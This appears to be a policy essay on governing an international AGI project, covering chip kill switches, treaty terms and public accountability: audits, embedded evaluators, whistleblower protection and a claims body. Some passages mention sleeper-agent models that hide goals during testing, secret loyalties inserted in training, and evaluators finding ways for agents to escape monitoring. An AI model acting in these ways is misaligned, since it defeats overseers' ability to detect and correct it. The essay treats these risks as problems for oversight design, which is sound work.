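Chips that need regular permission to run would be the most useful kind of kill switch, because a host that seized them could not keep them running by cutting their connection. If the founders renewed permission every week, the host would have at most a week of normal use. In one design, a chip without permission falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, so 100,000 seized chips would do the work of 1,000.

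Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count and limit their own computation, and another four years to put enough of them into use. An AGI project could avoid most of the second period by buying the first chips for its own sites. If development had started in April 2026, those chips would be ready between late 2027 and early 2030. But a government with a captured data centre could take chips apart to look for weaknesses. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips nobody can break. Chips that reveal tampering would warn the other founders but would not stop the host.

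Kill switches also create risks. If any founder could shut down the whole project, a hacker, an accident or a blackmailer in any of nine countries could do so. A 1 percent yearly chance of misuse in each country would add up to almost 9 percent for the project. Requiring several founders to agree would be safer but slower.

Forethought also thinks the United States might refuse to give others this power. It suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the eight founders other than the United States could destroy about 22 percent of them. The United States might accept this version because it would not prevent a takeover.

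Sharing the model may therefore protect members better than trying to shut it down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can enforce agreed rules. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how a developer could use such chips to give other countries a working copy of its model that the developer could not take back. Those countries could use the model privately but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards.

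*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between relying on a foreign-run service and having a model that can run under national control. If every founder had its own copy, a president who seized the American sites would not be the only one with AGI. But with more chips, the United States could still run more copies and build the next model faster.

### Can members check a model's loyalties?

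The draft treaty suggests the model spec should prevent an AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members could read the spec and test whether the model follows it. Davidson and colleagues would add rules requiring models to obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI, and alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

Such rules can conflict. Suppose a president orders the model to lock out the other founders, and an American court finds the order lawful. A model trained to obey the law would need a rule for whether the treaty or the court's decision takes precedence. The spec could settle this in advance by barring the model from helping to change who controls the project until six founders have confirmed the change.

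A secret loyalty is much harder to find, because the model would behave well during tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become much harder to detect as AI became more capable.

One recommendation is to divide the work so that nobody controls every stage of training. In an international project, staff from different founding countries could write the model's specification, prepare the training data, review the code and run the training. Someone who wanted to make the model secretly loyal to them would need accomplices from several countries. Once training ended, each founder could store a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from them that changes if anyone alters the model. Founders could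 later use the fingerprint to check that nobody had tampered with the model, but it would not rule out a secret loyalty inserted during training. Every authorised update would need a new check.

An outsider could run some tests without seeing the weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Britain's AI institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure part of a computer where neither side could see the other's material. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, which is far smaller than today's models, and both the model and the questions were already public. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 chips could not yet protect a job spread across several chips this way, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

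An AI with a secret loyalty could still behave well on a set of questions, so auditors would also need to examine its training data and internal workings, probably with the help of capable AI. If the project had a monopoly, the best AI for the job would be its own, which might share the same loyalty. Members could reduce this problem by paying the standby contractor discussed earlier to train a separate model for audits. The project would then have to give a second company considerable computing power and access to its secrets, but that may be worthwhile for this purpose.

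### Could the temporary terms become permanent?

Forethought would have the treaty's terms last at most five years after AGI, because nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people could do it better later with AI's help. Fixed voting weights might also become unfair as populations changed.

By the time members negotiate after AGI, the strongest might no longer need the others. If AGI made the economy double every year, after five years it would be 32 times its original size. A country that controlled most of that growth could refuse to negotiate. The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. Intelsat's temporary rules stayed in force until governments replaced them, about three years later than planned. A similar delay after AGI could permanently determine who held power.

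The United States could use its simple majority to choose the experts who decide whether AGI has arrived, and so influence when the five years begin. If it had two thirds of the votes under the draft treaty, it could also amend the treaty to postpone the deadline.

A long interim period is also risky because leaders change. In MacAskill and Hadshar's model, if four American leaders served before permanent terms took effect, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one would want autocracy. That leader would control ordinary decisions while in office.

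Members could discourage delay by agreeing in advance what would happen at the deadline. For example, the American share of the votes could fall below half, or all training of more capable models could stop until members signed a new agreement. The first option would give the United States a reason to settle on time but might encourage other members to stall. Stopping the training would put pressure on everyone, as long as no rival outside the project was close behind. Members would need to protect either rule from amendment, ideally by requiring every founder's consent to change it.

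Forethought has also proposed a quicker process. When AI reached certain abilities, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the consequences. Negotiations would then take place earlier, while other countries might still have some bargaining power. But Intelsat's members took more than two years to agree on a permanent text, so governments would need most of a treaty ready before the month began.

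## How could the public hold the project to account?

Citizens could hold an international AGI project to account only indirectly. Voters choose governments, which would appoint delegates to oversee the project's managers, who would in turn hire companies to build the model. To make up for this, the treaty would have to create outside bodies that can see secret evidence, delay decisions and compensate people who are harmed. Similar bodies exist in other fields, but governments have often obstructed them.

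Warnings have to pass up the same chain, from the company to voters. Suppose the company finds a fault in a model, and each of the four links has an 80 percent chance of passing the warning on. Voters then have a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of hearing about it. The 80 percent is invented, but people at every link have some reason to keep quiet. For example, the company is waiting to be paid, and ministers want to be re-elected. If harm follows, ministers can say they relied on the managers, who can say they relied on the company's tests.

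### Why could so much stay hidden?

Some secrecy would be necessary, because a full account of how a model breaks into computers would help others do the same. But officials usually decide for themselves what is secret, and they can use that power to hide mistakes. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but described poor maintenance of the aircraft.

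Intelligence services also tend to share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. If the project adopted this custom, one member could stop another member's parliament from seeing a test result.

If the project hired private companies, the public would have access to less information about it, because freedom-of-information laws mainly cover public bodies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled that data from a privately run diabetes study were not government records, although the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. For the same reason, an AI contractor might not have to disclose its training logs. Contracts can partly solve this problem. The US Energy Department accepts requests for a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property, though it can still withhold trade secrets.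 An AGI project would need its own disclosure rules, because it would not be an agency of any one government.

The third obstacle is that national courts usually cannot hear cases against international organisations. This immunity stops a member government from interfering through its own courts, but it can also leave victims without compensation. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN had agreed to a claims commission but never set one up. It rejected the victims' claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity.

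In 2019, international organisations lost a little of their protection from lawsuits in American courts. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishermen from Gujarat in India sued the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station that they said was polluting their land and water. A 1945 law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 American law has let people sue them over some commercial activities. The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the weaker immunity that foreign governments have today.

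The villagers still lost. In 2020 a federal judge found that their complaint was really about how the company had built and run the plant in India, so it did not concern commercial activity in the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022.

An AGI project that sold access to a model from an American data centre might be easier to sue. But the Supreme Court noted that an organisation's charter can give it more immunity than the 1945 law does, and the governments drafting an AGI treaty might well want that extra immunity. Private developers have no such protection. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

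### Parliamentary committees with security clearance

Legislators with security clearance could question the project's managers and contractor in private. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, questions the intelligence services this way, but the government can delay publication of the committee's reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it for publication before the December election, and the public could not read it until July 2020.

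The US Congress has more power because it controls the budget, but it has also met resistance. While the Senate intelligence committee was investigating the CIA's torture of prisoners, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The agency's inspector general confirmed this in 2014. The committee published a long summary that December, but its full report of about 6,700 pages remains secret.

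If each parliament had only its own committee, each committee might see only the information its own government held. Members of national parliaments and the European Parliament jointly oversee Europol, the EU's police agency. They can question its director and request documents, but their conclusions are not binding. A joint committee for an AGI project would need automatic access to everything the delegates see. It should also be able to delay a release, or the next payment of public money, for a fixed period, because managers could otherwise ignore its criticism.

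### A joint audit office

Auditors from the member countries could check how the project spends its money. NATO has a joint board of six auditors, who usually come from national audit offices. They can criticise spending but can't stop it, and they report to a council of the member governments. The council decides what to publish, and for much of NATO's history it published very little.

Some national auditors can block government plans. In October 2025, Italy's Court of Audit refused to approve the government's €13.5 billion plan for a bridge to Sicily, so the plan could not take effect. Ministers can override such a refusal, but they must publicly take political responsibility for doing so.

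An AGI project's auditors could have a similar power over large contracts. To use it, the auditors would need the open tenders and audit trails that Kalash recommends for government purchases of AI. They could find out that a contractor would earn a bonus for releasing a model by December, but would need other experts to tell them whether the model was safe.

### What have AI companies let outsiders see?

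Independent evaluators would test the models and examine how the company trained them. In September 2026, American AI companies promised to admit such evaluators, and what has happened since shows the effects of letting a company set the terms of its own inspection.

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of the models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The one-page accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

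On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would therefore choose an auditor who reports to its own directors. The directors may learn more this way, but the accord as described does not require them to tell the public what they find.

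Embedded evaluators can dig deeper than an auditor who visits occasionally, but their access varies a great deal:

| Evaluators | Staff and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, for three weeks in July and August | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI removed |
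| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | Its results, though Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training data, and approved employees | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Findings about released models only |

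External evaluators who tested OpenAI's AI monitoring system in a summer trial gave the company a 61-page report, but the public received only a summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

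OpenAI named its four current evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo and Transluce, have published detailed terms. Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo is approached by an employee who is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes an outside safety researcher who says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

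Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not give Transluce power to delay a release.

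Anthropic has given METR broader access, but readers still can't check some of the most important evidence. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The managers of an AGI project could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its progress, so someone else would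 have to approve each redaction.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. It says governments or a shared fund should eventually provide the money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, give it other significant business, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

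Accenture fits the second condition poorly, because it and Anthropic had set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Experts without such connections may be hard to find in a small field. An international project could at least remove the financial problem by giving evaluators a fixed share of its budget for several years, which managers could not cut after a bad report.

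Evaluators would also need enough staff. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Even a well-staffed team can miss dangers, because a model may behave differently outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing single models to groups of agents. An evaluator's approval would therefore be useful evidence that a model was safe, but not a guarantee.

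### Would compulsory checks work better?

Illinois now requires safety audits by law, and California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. A company cannot cancel a legally required audit when it becomes inconvenient. But a state law might not apply to an international project, because the project's treaty could exempt it and perhaps its contractor's work too. The treaty would need to require audits itself.

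On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI that is good at hacking. The body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists say voluntary promises are not enough, and want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

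Not everyone thinks a new body is needed. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and mainly blames poor engineering for the recent incidents. A registry could still help if he is right, since engineers learn from other people's accidents.

Such a body would have the advantage of not sharing in an AGI project's profits. It could inspect the project on behalf of non-member countries, but it would need a legal right of entry. It would also need some power to delay a release, because the project could ignore standards and a registry.

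### Protecting people who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders do. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings could discourage their former colleagues from talking to evaluators.

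Hastings-Woodhouse bases her procedure for anonymous safety objections on one used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people review the case, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. In an AGI project, a representative could speak for employees so that managers would not learn who they were.

American law protects government contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An AI engineer might have good reason to worry but be unable to prove that much. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore discusses protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A treaty would have to extend this protection to every country where the project had staff.

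Senior officials can still block complaints made through legal channels. In 2019 an American intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, so it should have gone to Congress within days, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it after consulting the Justice Department. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. An AGI project's employees should therefore be able to take complaints directly to the parliamentary committee.

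### Publication after a fixed delay

Governments already release many secrets after a set time. American agencies must normally declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, but officials use exceptions in the rules. The State Department's 1989 volume of documents on Iran in the early 1950s left out the American role in the 1953 coup. The department published a fuller volume in 2017, 64 years after the coup.

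Waiting 25 years would make little sense for AGI, because Forethought wants members to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, and voters would need to know before then how the project had behaved. The treaty could require the project to publish each release decision within 90 days, along with members' votes and objections. Technical details that would help someone build or misuse a model could stay secret for longer. An independent judge, rather than the project's managers, should decide which details qualify.

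### Who would compensate the victims?

Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. If an international organisation launched the object and does not pay the compensation it owes within six months, the country making the claim can claim it from the organisation's members. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and settled for 3 million in 1981.

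Individuals can't make claims under that convention, so they depend on their government to claim for them. An AGI project should let people apply directly to a claims body with its own judges. Members should pay into a compensation fund before the first release. One percent of the cost of a $1 trillion training run would put $10 billion in the fund. Victims would still have to show that the project's model had contributed to the harm, so the project would have to keep records of how people used the model and give the judges access to them.

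Governments have a selfish reason to create such a body, because a fair claims process would make the project's immunity easier to defend in Europe. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether people had a reasonable alternative to suing an international organisation in a national court.

### A disputed release

In one hypothetical case, the contractor reports that a new model is ready to sell. The model is very good at finding flaws in banking software, but the contractor says its safeguards will prevent misuse. Two founding members, Japan and the Netherlands, think the tests were too easy, and the test results are classified.

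Under Forethought's voting rules, two of the nine founders cannot block the release alone. Without outside checks, their delegates could not explain their objections in public, and the contractor might be the only party that had tested the model. Suppose the release goes ahead and criminals use the model to empty bank accounts in Brazil, which is not a member. The managers could blame the contractor's tests, the contractor could point to the members' approval, and the members could refuse to discuss classified evidence. The Brazilian customers could sue the criminals if they were found, but might have no court in which to sue the project.

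The table shows how the same decision could work if the treaty contained all six remedies. The time limits are only examples.

| Who | What they learn | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | All test results and training records | Repeat the tests and delay release for up to 30 days |
| The contractor's engineers | Problems they have seen in their own work | Report them anonymously and require a review |
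| Joint audit office | The contract, including any bonus for early release | Suspend the bonus |
| Joint parliamentary committee | The evaluators' full report and the two members' objections | Delay release for another 30 days |
| The public | At once, that two members object; within 90 days, the votes and an edited version of the reasons | Question their own governments |
| Claims body | The secret evidence and records of how people used the model | Order the project to compensate the bank's customers |

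The other members could still release the model after 60 days, but Japan and the Netherlands would have had that time to win over two more founders, enough to block the release. If the release went ahead and the theft followed, the project would pay the customers first. It could then recover the money from the contractor if the contractor had hidden bad test results. Ministers who had voted for the release would have to defend a decision with their countries' names on it.

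### Would oversight cause dangerous delays or leaks?

A review that stops research could let a close rival catch up. If the project is six months ahead, a 60-day pause would use up about a third of its lead. But the project can continue its research while the committee decides whether to let businesses buy a finished model, so delaying the release would mainly cost money and postpone the model's benefits.

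The conflict is sharper when the project wants to use a new model in its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of her expert board to approve that step, based on a safety case. This could slow the project considerably, especially as she thinks developers may not yet be able to make a sound safety case for much more advanced models. But an intelligence explosion could begin at this step, so it is one of the worst places to save time. The project could reduce the delay by letting evaluators start work while the model is still training.

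She would also let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve a pause longer than an hour. That would limit the damage a spy or disgruntled employee could do, although repeated stoppages would still be costly.

Emergency reporting can be quick if people practise it. An American system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. An AGI project could likewise rehearse warnings to its overseers. The project might also need an exception allowing it to deploy a model before the review was finished, for example to stop a cyberattack. The treaty should make any emergency approval expire within days unless the committee renewed it, because managers would otherwise be tempted to call every urgent release an emergency.

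Leaks are a fair concern, and AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to their rivals. Suppose a project has 5,000 staff with access to secrets and adds 60 overseers. If overseers are as likely to leak as staff, the expected number of leaks rises by only 1.2 percent. The increase could be larger if legislators talked to journalists or foreign spies targeted overseers. But overseers do not need a copy of the weights, because they can test the model on the project's own devices and read documents on site. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI, using company devices that never left the building.
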